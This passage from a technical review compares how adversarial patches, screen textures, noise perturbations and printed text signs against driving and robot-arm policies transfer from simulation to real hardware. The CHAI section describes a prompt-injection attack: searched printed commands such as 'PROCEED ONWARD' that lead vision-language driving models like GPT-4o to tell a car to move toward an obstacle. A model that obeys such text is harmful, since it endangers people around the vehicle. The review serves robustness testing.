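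*Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports another injection test, on an experimental autonomous vehicle with a PIXLOOP-Hooke chassis. Software generated adversarial noise as the vehicle drove and added it to the camera input. The vehicle left its route in seven of ten attacked runs and in none of ten clean ones. The 95% intervals, 40% to 89% and 0 to 28%, don't overlap, so the attack clearly had an effect. But the comparison was with clean images rather than random noise, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from optimising the noise.

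### Patterns on a moving screen

The RACECAR/J team suspected that the monitor had altered their colours, but they didn't test a texture that allowed for this. *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chahe, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested a patch that allowed for a screen's colour changes, using two small Rosmaster R2 cars. One car displayed the patch on a seven-inch screen on its side. The other used a camera and an object detector to read a traffic sign at a crossing. The patch was meant to make the detector report a stop sign where the real sign stood, so that the camera car would stop and let the other go first.

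The team photographed images on the screen and trained a small network to predict how the camera would record them. During the search, the program passed each patch through this network before pasting it into recorded images of the crossing. The team optimised one patch for each of three distance ranges, and the car with the screen switched between them as the distance changed. They also made a single patch for all distances, and a printed patch for which the search penalised colours a printer can't reproduce.

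For each sign, the table shows the share of about 1,000 frames in which the detector reported a stop sign with more than 50% confidence.

| Real sign | Switching patches | Single patch on screen | Printed patch | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 39.9% | 30.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Turn | 27.4% | 22.1% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 18.0% | 15.2% | 2.0% | 0% |

Patches optimised without the screen network worked in simulation, where the program pasted them into images, but their success rate fell to zero on the real screen. The patches looked sharper and had clearer colours in the images than on the screen. Differences in the background can't explain the failure, because the images showed the real crossing. A better model of the screen recovered much of the lost effect. The RACECAR/J textures might have improved in the same way.

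The team blames the printed patch's poor results on the limited range of printable colours. Another possible cause is that they trained their colour network on photographs of the screen, not of prints. Photographing test prints under the same light and training a second network on them would help distinguish between the two explanations.

These percentages measure only detection. Whether a false detection stops the car depends on how the planner uses it. Suppose that 40% of frames contain a false stop sign and that frames are independent. The car will almost certainly stop within ten frames if one detection is enough, but the chance falls to 31% if the planner requires three in a row. The team shows the camera car stopping in example runs but doesn't report how many drives it attacked, so the driving part is only a demonstration. The team also didn't test a random patch on the screen, but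 the lit screen alone is unlikely to have caused the detections, because optimised patches gave different results with and without the colour network.

Chahe and colleagues also took patches they had made indoors and tried them outdoors at different times of day. The patches still fooled the detector in many frames, but less reliably in harsh light.

*Beyond Crash* used patches on a leading vehicle to divert the one behind it in simulation, and also tested the attack physically with a Donkey Car. The attacking car drove ahead with a phone screen on its back. The victim, which was supposed to go straight throughout, sent its camera images to a server running TCP, one of the driving agents from the CARLA tests. In one room, the phone showed a patch meant to make the victim steer left, then one for going straight, then one for steering right.

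| Patch on the phone | Average steering angle, room 1 | Average steering angle, room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.4° | +0.3° |
| Left | −20.5° | not used |
| Straight | −5.3° | +0.2° |
| Right | +13.1° | +10.0° |

Negative angles are to the left. There was no random patch, but the left and right patches had opposite effects, which would not be expected if the screen had merely distracted the policy. The victim may still have been following the car in front. A run in which that car took the same path with a blank screen would test this.

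The phone kept each patch in view for several seconds, whereas the RACECAR/J drove past its monitor during a single turn. The team had also varied brightness, contrast, size and blur during optimisation. Either difference could explain why these patches had a clearer effect. But the paper shows only one steering record for each room and doesn't state the number of runs, so the test shows that the attack can work, but not how often.

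The Donkey Car test also left out an important part of the simulated attack, because its patches followed a fixed schedule instead of responding to the victim. It therefore gives no physical success rate to compare with the one from CARLA.

### Printed patches and printed words

*Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested printed patches on two commercial robot cars, a JetBot and a LIMO. One language model chose a manoeuvre from the camera image, and another converted the manoeuvre into wheel speeds or steering angles. The attackers had no access to the driving model. They photographed a stop sign and an obstacle car on the track, then optimised patches on the photographs with CLIP, a public model that matches images to text. They stuck the printed patches on the sign and the obstacle car.

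Each car drove three routes, with three attacked runs and three clean runs per route, for 36 runs in all. A run succeeded if the car finished without a collision.

| Car | Successful clean runs | Successful attacked runs |
|---|---|---|
| JetBot | 7 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| LIMO | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Overall, the failure rate rose from 28% to 89%. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large only about once in 2,000 experiments. This is good evidence that something about the patches caused crashes, but the team did not test a random patch, so how much the optimisation contributed is unknown.

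The result also cannot measure the gap between simulation and reality, because the team's CARLA test used a different driving model, attack and measure of success. In that test, the model received faint digital noise every 50 frames, and its average driving score fell by 19%. The much larger physical effect therefore does not mean that CARLA understated the danger of the patches.

An attacker can also print an instruction for the driving model to read. *CHAI* (2025) describes a search that chooses the words and colours of such a sign. A language model generates short commands, and the program draws them into photographs and keeps the versions that most often change the driving model's answer. For the physical test, the team placed a second robot car in front of a small research car, so that the correct response was to stop, and put printed signs, such as "PROCEED ONWARD", on or beside the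 second car.

| Driving model | Told the car to proceed, no sign | Sign on the obstacle | Sign beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 88% | 93% |
| InternVL | 17% | 54% | 42% |

Printed words probably work better through a camera than a fine colour pattern does, because letters are large and the model only has to read them. In a digital test on street scenes, GPT-4o gave the attacker's command in 66% of cases when a search chose only the words and the colours were plain, and in 84% when the search also chose the colours.

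The physical percentages come from photographs taken by the robot's camera in different positions and light, not from complete drives, in which a car that receives one wrong command may receive the right one a moment later. The clean photographs had no sign, so a sign with irrelevant words would have been a better control. Still, the large difference for GPT-4o is hard to attribute to the presence of an unfamiliar object, because the model's output gave the sign's text as the reason for moving forward.

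### MetAdv

A common test platform could make such comparisons easier. *MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one that connects the CARLA simulator to physical vehicles. In its top layer, testers use a common set of commands to choose an attack and a driving system. The middle layer runs the simulated scene, and the bottom layer sends control commands to real hardware. The platform includes 23 digital and ten physical attacks, and is listed as compatible with the JetBot, the LIMO and five makes or model lines of commercial car.

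Testers can start with software alone, then add hardware such as a driving cockpit, and finally use a complete vehicle. In tests with a human driver, the platform can record eye movements, brain activity and each time the driver takes over.

The three-page paper demonstrates the platform but reports no attack success rates in simulation or on a vehicle. If a real car only carries out commands that a policy computed from simulated images, the test covers the differences between simulated and real vehicle dynamics, but not those between simulated and real camera images.

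## The same perturbations run in simulation and on wheeled robots

Testers have to make, mount and light every printed or displayed pattern, so they usually try only a few, often without a matching run in a simulator. Perturbations that software adds to the camera images are much quicker to test. Two groups have compared pass-or-fail results for dozens of them in a simulator and on a wheeled robot, and their findings were opposite. Adversarial attacks caused more failures in simulation than on a real Donkey Car, but patches of noise caused fewer failures in simulation than on a real LeoRover, a small four-wheeled research robot.

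### Thirty-six attacks on a Donkey Car

Stocco and colleagues tested three published steering networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch. They built the simulated track from a photograph of the real one and matched the two cameras' height, field of view and frame rate. They trained each network twice, once on 30 simulated laps and once on 30 real ones. All six resulting policies then drove 50 unperturbed laps without leaving the track, so any failure under attack is very probably due to the attack.

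The method for making the universal perturbations came from *Adversarial Driving* (Wu, Yunas and colleagues, 2021). The program goes through a recorded drive frame by frame to build a perturbation that makes the policy steer to one side, for example to the right. If the policy already steers right on a frame, the program moves on. Otherwise, it changes the image along the policy's gradient until the steering flips to the right, adds part of that change to the perturbation, and clips the total to a size limit. It makes many passes through the recording.

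Stocco and colleagues made each perturbation from the training images of the policy under attack, so their comparison covers only verdict transfer. Each perturbation was meant to prevent either left or right turns, and was active for the whole lap or only near one of the track's four bends. The team used two strengths, which gave 12 conditions per network, and ran each condition for one lap in simulation and one on the real car.

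| Network | Failures in simulation | Failures on the real car | Conditions more severe in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 0 |
| Chauffeur | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 8 |
| Epoch | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 8 |
| Total | 32 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 16 |

The severity score is higher if the car leaves the track early in the lap or doesn't get back onto it. The other 20 conditions were equally severe in both settings, and none was more severe on the real car. All 22 physical failures therefore also occurred in simulation, a recall of 100%. Simulation produced 32 failures in total, so precision was 69%.

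DAVE-2 accounts for 12 of the 20 equal scores, but it received the worst possible score in every run, so its results can't show which setting was harder.

Chauffeur accounts for eight of the ten conditions in which only the simulated car failed. Without it, the simulated car failed in all 24 conditions and the real car in 22. The real Chauffeur policy failed in 68 of 95 tests with ordinary image corruptions, compared with 63 for the simulated one, so it was not robust in general. The search may have found only weak perturbations for the real Chauffeur policy, in which case a better search would have made it fail too. Testers could check this by adding the perturbations to recorded real frames and measuring how far the steering shifts.

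Stocco and colleagues offer a different explanation. Real images are noisier and more varied, they argue, while the pixel values in simulated images are more predictable and so easier to attack. Data from Wu and colleagues suggest how variety could weaken a universal perturbation. They measured the average change in steering in a driving simulator, on a scale where 1 is a full turn to one side:

| Strength | Random noise | Universal perturbation | New perturbation for every frame |
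|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 0.028 | 0.13 | 2.45 |

The universal perturbation stopped improving at a strength of about 2, because in some places it pushed the steering opposite to the intended direction. A wider variety of images would probably make this problem worse. If so, a perturbation optimised over more varied real frames should recover some of the lost effect, but the Donkey Car study didn't test this.

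Wu and colleagues also trained a policy for a real TurtleBot 3, a small wheeled robot, and report that it was vulnerable. But all their measurements come from the simulator, so they provide no second comparison with hardware.

### Ordinary corruptions on the same car

The Donkey Car team also tested three networks on 19 ordinary image corruptions, such as fog, blur and added noise, at five levels each, for a total of 285 pairs of runs. These corruptions are not optimised, so comparing them with the universal attack helps show whether the simulator exaggerates the effects of all disturbances or only optimised ones.

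| Change to the images | Pairs | Failures in simulation | Failures on the real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal attack | 36 | 32 (89%) | 22 (61%) |
| Noise | 60 | 45 (75%) | 43 (72%) |
| Blur | 75 | 54 (72%) | 62 (83%) |
| Weather | 60 | 56 (93%) | 53 (88%) |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 45 | 27 (60%) | 38 (84%) |
| Lower resolution and distortion | 45 | 15 (33%) | 10 (22%) |
| All corruptions | 285 | 197 (69%) | 206 (72%) |

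The corruptions were more severe on the real car in 76 pairs, more severe in simulation in 44, and equally severe in 165. The team concludes that corruptions do more harm in reality, but the failure counts show this only for blur and for changes in brightness, contrast and saturation. This may be because real frames already contain motion blur and uneven light before the software adds more. For Epoch, the overall trend was reversed, with 16 pairs worse in simulation and 11 worse on the real car.

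The simulated and real cars differed more in recoveries than in failures. In simulation, the car got back onto the track and finished the lap in 45 of its 197 failed runs, while the real car did so in only 15 of 206. The real car therefore left the track for good 191 times, compared with 152 in simulation. Counting every departure from the track as the same kind of failure would hide most of this gap.

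Precision also has to be compared with the physical failure rate, which it would equal if simulated and real failures were unrelated. The team lists 25 runs that passed in simulation but failed on the real car, which puts precision for corruptions at about 92%, well above the 72% baseline. For the universal attack, precision was 69% against a baseline of 61%. On this car, a simulated failure was therefore good evidence of a real one for ordinary corruptions, but weak evidence for adversarial attacks.

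### Sixty noise perturbations on a LeoRover

*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) tested the same policy and perturbations in simulation and on a real robot. The policy followed a taped track by converting camera images into forward and turning speeds. Each perturbation consisted of up to ten small circles of random noise that covered less than 10% of the image.

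The search first estimated which parts of the image most influenced the policy's steering, then made circles more likely to appear there. Over 1,000 rounds, it added, removed, moved or resized circles and kept the versions that changed the steering most while altering the fewest pixels. It scored every version on 51 varied camera images, so that a perturbation could not succeed by exploiting a single view.

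Thirty searches produced 600 perturbations, and the team ran each one twice in the Gazebo simulator. In the median search, 70% of the perturbations made the simulated rover leave the track. A search that placed circles without guidance reached 54%, so noise in the image often caused failure even when it was placed less carefully. The team did not test the unguided perturbations on the robot, so the physical results don't show how much the guidance contributed.

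Sohail and colleagues chose 30 perturbations that had caused a failure in simulation and 30 that had not, then ran each one once on the real rover. The paper doesn't describe how they applied the circles on the rover, but it defines the circles as changes to the camera image, so they presumably added them digitally. If so, the test covers whether the patterns transfer to the real rover, but not whether they still work when printed or displayed.

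The rover failed with 43 of the 60 perturbations. The team compared each physical run with both simulated runs of the same perturbation, which gave 120 comparisons:

| | Robot failed | Robot stayed on track |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover failed | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stayed on track | 28 | 31 |

Simulated failures predicted physical failures with 95% precision (58 of 61) and 67% recall (58 of 86). The physical run failed in 47% (28 of 59) of the cases where the simulated run did not.

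The 120 comparisons use only 60 physical results, each counted twice. This doesn't change the percentages, but it makes them less certain than if they came from 120 independent tests. If about 30 perturbations passed in simulation and 14 of those failed on the robot, the 95% interval for the share of missed failures is 30% to 64%.

### Estimating the rover's overall failure rate

The raw recall and physical failure rate depend on the team's decision to choose equal numbers of simulated failures and non-failures. In the full set, failures were more common. With the median of 70% as the simulated failure rate, the expected physical rate is

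$$0.70 \times 0.95 + 0.30 \times 0.47 \approx 0.81.$$

The simulator would therefore underestimate the failure rate by about 11 percentage points. The same weighting raises recall from 67% to 82%, because missed failures come only from simulated non-failures, which make up 30% of the full set instead of half.

This is a rough estimate. The 70% is a median over searches, not the share of all 600 perturbations that caused failures. If that share were 60% or 80%, the physical estimate would be 76% or 86%. The uncertainty in the 47% gives about the same range. The team also selected perturbations by how soon the simulated rover failed or how many pixels the perturbation changed, rather than at random.

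Chance differences between runs can't easily explain the gap. If chance were the only difference between simulation and reality, the rover would be as likely to fail only in simulation as only in reality. After weighting, it failed only in simulation in about 3% of cases and only in reality in about 14%.

The track is a more likely cause. The simulated track was a large oval with long straights, while the real one was U-shaped, with tighter turns and less room to recover. The team used different shapes to see whether the results held on more than one layout, but the extra physical failures may therefore come from the harder track rather than from errors in simulating the camera or the robot.

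The definitions of failure also differed. In simulation, the rover failed when its centre was too far from the middle of the road. On the real track, it failed only when both front wheels crossed the line and the line disappeared from the camera's view. The real-track definition looks harder to meet, so it probably doesn't explain the extra failures on the robot.

A bigger problem is that the paper does not report a clean failure rate for either track. The team required two clean laps before continuing after a recharge or a lost connection, but the paper does not say how many clean laps the rover drove in total. If the policy sometimes failed on the tighter track without a perturbation, some of the 43 physical failures would have happened anyway.

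Sohail and colleagues also compared the time to failure for the 27 perturbations that caused failures in both settings. The correlation was 0.62, so perturbations that made the simulated rover fail quickly tended to do the same on the robot. The published p-value of 0.00000025 fits a sample of 58 pairs of runs. With 27 perturbations, it would be about 0.0006, and the 95% interval for the correlation would be roughly 0.31 to 0.81. The correlation is still statistically significant, but the team deliberately included the shortest and longest simulated failure times, which tends to raise a correlation.

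### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies' results on missed failures conflict less than they seem to, because the Donkey Car study had almost no opportunity to observe any under its universal attack. The attack produced only four simulated runs without a failure, all with Chauffeur, and none of the four failed on the real car. With so few runs, the 95% interval for the share of missed failures is 0 to 49%, which includes the LeoRover's 47%.

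The results differ more clearly in false alarms, the simulated failures that did not recur on the physical robot. The Donkey Car had ten among its 32 simulated adversarial failures, and the LeoRover had three among its 61. The type of perturbation may explain part of this difference. A universal perturbation relies on precise pixel values to steer a particular policy in a chosen direction. Random noise in an important part of the image can hide a line or create false edges, and its exact values probably matter less.

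The different tracks explain the LeoRover's extra failures in reality better than the type of perturbation does. If noise were generally more harmful on real robots, the Donkey Car should also have failed more often in reality, but its noise tests led to 45 failures in simulation and 43 on the physical car.

The studies also differed in whether they used the same policy in simulation and reality. The Donkey Car team trained a separate policy for each, so each policy drove in the setting it was trained for, but the two may differ in robustness for reasons unrelated to the simulator. Using one policy in both settings, as with the LeoRover, avoids this problem, but the policy may fail even without an attack in a setting that differs from its training.

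In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco show how large the second problem can be. They trained DAVE-2 only on real images and ran it on a Donkey Car and in a matching simulator, without any attack. On a course with obstacles on and just after a bend, it failed in all five simulated runs and none of the five real ones.

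### Testing the images and the car separately

The 2025 study also included two set-ups that mixed simulation and reality. In one, the real car drove while its policy received simulated images. In the other, the policy received real images with virtual obstacles pasted in, much as in digital injection. Besides DAVE-2, the team tested a modular system that detected obstacles with a depth sensor and planned a path around them. The table shows the failures in the three cases where simulation and reality disagreed.

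| Test | Full simulation | Real car, simulated images | Real car, real images with virtual obstacles | Full reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, obstacles near a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| DAVE-2, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, obstacles near a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The same simulator produced false alarms in one test and missed failures in two others. Only the difference in the first test would be statistically significant on its own, because the other two tests had too few runs.

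For DAVE-2 near the bend, replacing the simulated car with the real one did not change the results, but using real images removed all the failures, so the rendering gap was the cause. The modular system's failures also came from sensing. When the team gave it the obstacles' true positions, it passed all eight runs in simulation and all eight in reality.

The simulated car's movements were inaccurate too. It covered 30% more distance than the real car with the same throttle commands. Its turning radius in left turns was about 1.0 metre, compared with 1.8 for the real car, so a mistaken steering command to the left would move it almost twice as far sideways over a short stretch. If the simulator in the earlier attack study had a similar fault, this could have exaggerated the effects of some attacks. It can't be the whole explanation, because it should also have exaggerated the failures from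 ordinary corruptions.

These set-ups could help explain why an attack makes the simulated car fail but not the real one. The tester could run the real car on simulated images that carry the perturbation made for them. If the attack works again, the difference probably comes from the images, and if not, from the car's movements. This test requires a policy that passes runs without perturbations in all the set-ups.

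The match between pasted and real obstacles also supports using digital injection instead of placing ordinary objects on the track. The RACECAR/J's weaker results with a monitor suggest that this support doesn't extend to adversarial colours.

Looking for the cause in recorded frames takes less work. In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) compared steering errors on individual images with failures of a whole drive, in simulation and on a small physical car. An earlier study by other researchers had found that image errors often looked acceptable even in drives that failed, partly because it averaged the errors over the whole drive. When Stocco and colleagues looked only at the frames just before a failure, they usually found that errors had built up.

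A tester can compare those frames between simulation and reality. If a perturbation causes equally large and lasting steering errors in both but only the simulated car leaves the track, the difference is probably due to how the cars move. If the errors are much smaller on the real car, the perturbation has lost much of its effect on the policy.

### Whether adversarial testing can stay in simulation

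Stocco and colleagues say in the discussion of their Donkey Car results that testers can reliably run adversarial tests in simulation alone. They reason that simulated results are conservative because no attack did more harm on the real car than in simulation. But in the paper's introduction, they write that simulated adversarial failures do not correlate with real ones. Both claims could be true if the simulator produced many false alarms but never missed a real failure.

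The evidence that simulation never misses a failure is weak, because it comes from one small car and one kind of attack, and only four simulated runs passed. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of simulated passes fail on the robot would take 59 independent passes with no physical failures. The LeoRover results suggest that simulation can miss failures, although the harder track weakens that evidence. The injected textures on the RACECAR/J also suggest this, because they caused larger errors on the real car than in the surrogate scene.

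The case is stronger for using simulation to find attacks worth testing on hardware. On the physical LeoRover, 95% of simulated failures recurred, so a tester who wanted 20 physical failures would need about 21 runs if they chose from the simulated failures, and about 42 if they chose from the simulated non-failures. However, testing only the simulated failures would leave recall unknown, meaning the share of all physical failures that the simulation predicts.

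Hardware tests are still needed when several simulators are used, because agreement among simulators can't establish that a real car would behave the same way. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) combines two simulators to predict a car's failures, but its reference is the Donkey Car simulator in place of the physical car. The paper justifies this on the grounds that steering commands had similar distributions in that simulator and on the real car. The study that found this similarity also found that the simulated and real cars took different paths.

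Few other studies provide comparable data. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies that measured or tried to reduce the gap between simulated and real driving. Only eight reported pass/fail results or how often the automated system disengaged. The reviewers call for sets of paired runs that include all four combinations of simulated and real outcomes, because missed failures and false alarms have different consequences. A false alarm wastes engineers' time, while a missed failure can leave a dangerous weakness in the robot.

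When hardware time is short, testers can use the policy's uncertainty to help decide which runs that passed in simulation to test first on the real car. The Donkey Car team estimated uncertainty by running the network several times on each image, with different units switched off at random, and measuring how much the steering varied. Among 86 runs that passed in simulation, 21 of the 42 with higher uncertainty failed on the real car, compared with four of the 44 with lower uncertainty. Testing only the higher-uncertainty group would have found 84% of the failures that simulation missed, with about half the runs.

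All 25 of those failures came from ordinary corruptions, so the result doesn't show that an adversarial attack is harmless when uncertainty is low. An optimised perturbation might make a policy steer wrongly without making its steering vary more than usual.

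## Robot arms and simulator-made patches and objects

The clearest paired results from simulation and reality for robot arms come from Lee and colleagues, who optimised textures in a simulator and then placed real objects with those textures in front of a robot. Unlike the Donkey Car's perturbations, which software added to the camera feed, these patterns had to work after being printed and viewed through a lens in room light. The tests therefore measure how well the patterns transfer across the rendering and dynamics gaps combined.

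### Textured objects in front of a Fetch robot

The policy had to move a gripper to a target object, using images from a camera on the robot's wrist. The team trained it in the ManiSkill3 simulator, then optimised the texture of a second object so that the gripper would move to that object instead. For the physical test, they used a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, and put textures on a cube and a cylinder. The target was a tomato soup can in environment A and a cube-shaped object in environment B.

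The team did 30 physical runs for each combination of environment and object, using five gripper starting positions in each of six object layouts. To pass, the gripper had to get within 10 cm of the target and be closer to it than to any other object. In simulation, the team ran 500 episodes per setting.

| Environment and object | Failures in simulation | Failures on the Fetch | 95% interval for the Fetch |
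|---|---|---|---|
| A, cube | 80.6% | 22 of 30 (73%) | 56% to 86% |
| A, cylinder | 84.6% | 23 of 30 (77%) | 59% to 88% |
| B, cube | 83.0% | 18 of 30 (60%) | 42% to 75% |
| B, cylinder | 85.4% | 19 of 30 (63%) | 46% to 78% |

The drop is larger than chance would explain only in environment B, where both simulated rates lie above the Wilson intervals for the real-world rates. The results in environment A are consistent with perfect transfer, but also with a loss of 25 percentage points.

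The average drop was 8 points in A and 23 in B, but a difference that large would appear about 8% of the time even if the true drops were equal, so these results don't establish that the textures transferred worse in B. Over all 120 runs, the Fetch failed 68% of the time (interval 60% to 76%), about 15 points below the 83% failure rate in simulation.

The intervals are calculated as if every run were independent, so they are probably too narrow. If outcomes within a layout had a correlation of 0.5, the 30 runs would provide about as much information as ten independent runs. The interval for the cube in environment B would then be 31% to 83%, which just includes the simulated rate.

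Still, these textures kept far more of their effect than the ones on the RACECAR/J's monitor. One likely reason is that Lee and colleagues varied the lighting during the search, while the RACECAR/J team did not account for the monitor's colours. The two studies measured different things, so the comparison is rough.

### The missing clean runs

The simulated runs all began from positions where the policy could reach the target without an attack, so the clean failure rate in simulation was close to zero. Lee and colleagues report no clean runs on the Fetch. Its clean failure rate could be well above zero, because the policy learned from simulated images and a gripper that floated freely, while a real gripper is attached to an arm whose joint limits and body can restrict its movement.

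Any failures in clean runs would make the real attack weaker than the table suggests. If the Fetch failed in 20% of clean runs, for example, the attack with the cube in environment B would have ruined half of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with 83% in simulation. The 15-point gap therefore probably underestimates how much effect the textures lost on the real robot.

The team didn't test a random texture on the Fetch either, but the gripper reached the adversarial object in 71 of the 120 runs, which partly makes up for the missing comparison. Ordinary failures would rarely end at that object, unless this policy moves the gripper toward any strange object.

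In a simulated test, when the team optimised the texture only to disrupt normal movement, the gripper went to the object in 0.04% of runs and missed its target in 15%. Optimising the texture to pull the gripper towards the object was therefore the main reason it went there in simulation, and very probably on the Fetch too.

The same test shows why wrist cameras matter. A texture that only disrupts the arm soon drops out of the camera's view and the policy recovers, whereas one that attracts the gripper stays in view and gets larger in the image as the arm approaches.

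### Viewing angle, light and obstructions

A wrist camera also sees a pattern from many angles during one run. To measure the effect of viewing angle, Lee and colleagues optimised a solid object and a flat patch in the same way and compared them in simulation. At an angle of zero, the camera looks straight at the patch.

| Viewing angle | Flat patch: arm misses target | Flat patch: arm goes to patch | Solid object: arm misses target | Solid object: arm goes to object |
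|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 degrees | 77% | 73% | 79% | 78% |
| 30 to 40 degrees | 65% | 46% | 74% | 64% |
| 60 to 70 degrees | 49% | 15% | 55% | 40% |
| 70 to 90 degrees | 44% | 11% | 57% | 34% |

At the steepest angles, the flat patch still disturbed the arm in many runs but could no longer steer it. How quickly the attack seems to fade therefore depends on how failure is defined. Between the first row and the last, the patch lost less than half its effect when measured by missed targets, but about 85% when measured by arrivals at the patch.

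All of this took place in simulation. If a tester simulates a patch seen from above but places the real one where the wrist camera sees it at a slant, the attack will work less well on the real robot, even if the rendering is perfect.

Changing the light during the run weakened the attack on the Fetch in both environments. The failure rate under changing light was 50% in both A and B. In B, it was 60% to 67% under steady light, from dim to bright. If each condition had 30 runs, as in the main test, the two environments together had 30 failures in 60 runs under changing light and 200 in 300 under steady light. A difference this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time.

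Brightness is also an unlikely cause of the larger drop in environment B, since the failure rate there barely depended on it. The team attributes the overall loss to lighting, shadows and print quality, but its tests isolate only the effect of lighting.

The researchers also ran trials with other objects covering 40% to 70% of the adversarial object, and the Fetch failed in 57% of runs in environment A and 50% in environment B. These rates include every missed target, so some failures may have happened because the covering objects blocked the gripper or hid the target. Clean runs with the same clutter would show how often that happened.

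### Where the patterns came from

Vision-language-action models are much larger than the Fetch's policy, and several attacks on them include a physical test. Such a test is evidence about transfer from simulation only if the pattern was made in a simulator, and some teams start from real images instead. In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) work in the opposite direction, making patches from real photographs and testing them in a simulator.

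| Study | Source of the pattern | Test on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Simulator | 82 failures in 120 runs |
| *One Patch, Many Policies* | Simulator | Both printed patches disrupted a robot (no counts in the main text) |
| *Tex3D* | Simulator | Textured objects on a real robot |
| *When Robots Obey the Patch* | Simulated images for one patch, real images for another | Every attacked run of three tasks failed |
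| Ye and colleagues | No simulated version of the arm's task | 8 of 15 runs redirected |
| Huang and colleagues | Recorded runs, with calibration to the real camera | Patch printed on paper |
| Fu and colleagues | Simulated images for one patch, real images for another | None |

Of the vision-language-action studies in the table, only *One Patch, Many Policies* and *Tex3D* clearly tested a simulator-made pattern on a real robot. Yang and colleagues also showed a two-armed robot a sphere that came from a simulator.

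*Tex3D* reports a task failure rate of up to 96.7%. This is the highest rate across tests in simulation and on a robot, so it doesn't measure how much effectiveness a texture loses between the two. The model performed fairly well when the object had different colours or random noise, but failed far more often with the optimised texture.

### A patch under the target object

*One Patch, Many Policies* (November 2026) describes a square patch, 25 cm wide, placed on the table under the object the robot has to handle. The team optimised it against FastWAM, then tested it unchanged on four other models. Each policy made 400 simulated runs per condition. The table shows how many runs failed with the stronger of the two optimised patches against FastWAM.

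| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 18 | 151 | 270 |
| LaWAM | 4 | 31 | 253 |
| Cosmos Policy | 6 | 56 | 245 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 15 | 50 | 200 |
| π0 | 28 | 95 | 296 |

A random patch accounts for 53% of the increase in failures for FastWAM and 11% to 25% for the other four policies. Without a random-patch test on the real robot, it is impossible to tell whether the printed patches behaved more as they did on FastWAM or on LaWAM. A statement that both printed patches "disrupt" a robot is therefore weak evidence that the optimised pattern transferred, even if every run failed.

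The patch's position mattered as much as its pattern. When the team moved the optimised patch to three other places on the table, FastWAM failed in only 14% to 27% of runs, compared with 38% for a random patch under the object. A tester who puts the printed patch in a slightly different place from the simulated one could easily mistake the effect of the move for a failure to transfer.

The team also chose which part of a task to disrupt by changing where they placed the patch. In simulated tasks with two objects to move, they put it under the second object, and 293 of 300 runs failed. In 265 of those, the robot had already handled the first object correctly. An overall failure rate would not show this pattern, so a physical test should record the step at which each run failed.

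### Every run failed, but the gap was large

*When Robots Obey the Patch* (November 2025) describes a single patch meant to work across many tasks and models. The team tested it on a real robot with three tasks: grasping, placing and another kind of manipulation. The robot failed in every attacked run, regardless of the patch's position.

The test repeated trials of three tasks "3 times", which could mean three attacked runs or nine. The 95% interval for the failure rate would be 44% to 100% with three runs and 70% to 100% with nine. The paper shows successful clean runs but doesn't state how many there were, or whether the printed patch came from simulated or real images. The robot result therefore shows that the attack can work but provides little evidence about transfer from simulation.

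Yet the same paper describes a large gap between "simulated" and "physical" attacks, based on figures from the LIBERO simulator. "Physical" means that the team made the patch with real images from BridgeData V2, a collection of robot recordings, and a model trained on them. The clean success rates are identical in the two settings, as one would expect if the same simulated runs were used for both.

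| Attacked model | Failures, no patch | Failures, patch from simulated images | Failures, patch from real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all four task groups | 2% | 94% | 60% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one version per task group | 3% | 57% | 39% |
| π0 | 8% | 14% | 17% |

The gap is clear for OpenVLA-OFT. For π0 it is slightly reversed, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance, and neither patch had much effect on that model.

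These results measure transfer from real images to a simulator, and patches may lose a different amount of effectiveness in the other direction. Real recordings have more clutter, noise and variety, so a patch that works across them may transfer more easily to clean simulated images than a simulator-made patch does to a messy room. If so, the table understates the loss from simulation to reality.

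Fu and colleagues found that a large loss can be avoided. They argue that a vision-language-action model has to locate its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement. Their patch weakens the model's response to the real arm and makes the patch resemble an arm, so the model plans from the wrong starting point. Robot arms look similar in photographs and simulators, which should help such a patch transfer to real robots.

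They tested it on 12 simulated models, with 500 runs each. The averages below exclude the model that the simulated patches were optimised against. On the remaining 11, the failure rate averaged 13% without a patch and 15% with random noise.

| Attack | Failures, patch from simulated images | Failures, patch from real images |
|---|---|---|
| Older attack that maximises errors in movement | 38% | 18% |
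| Patch that imitates the robot's arm | 62% | 60% |

The older attack lost most of its effect, while the arm-like patch lost almost none. Even an ordinary, unoptimised picture of a robot arm caused failures in 20% of runs, slightly more than the older attack did when made from real images.

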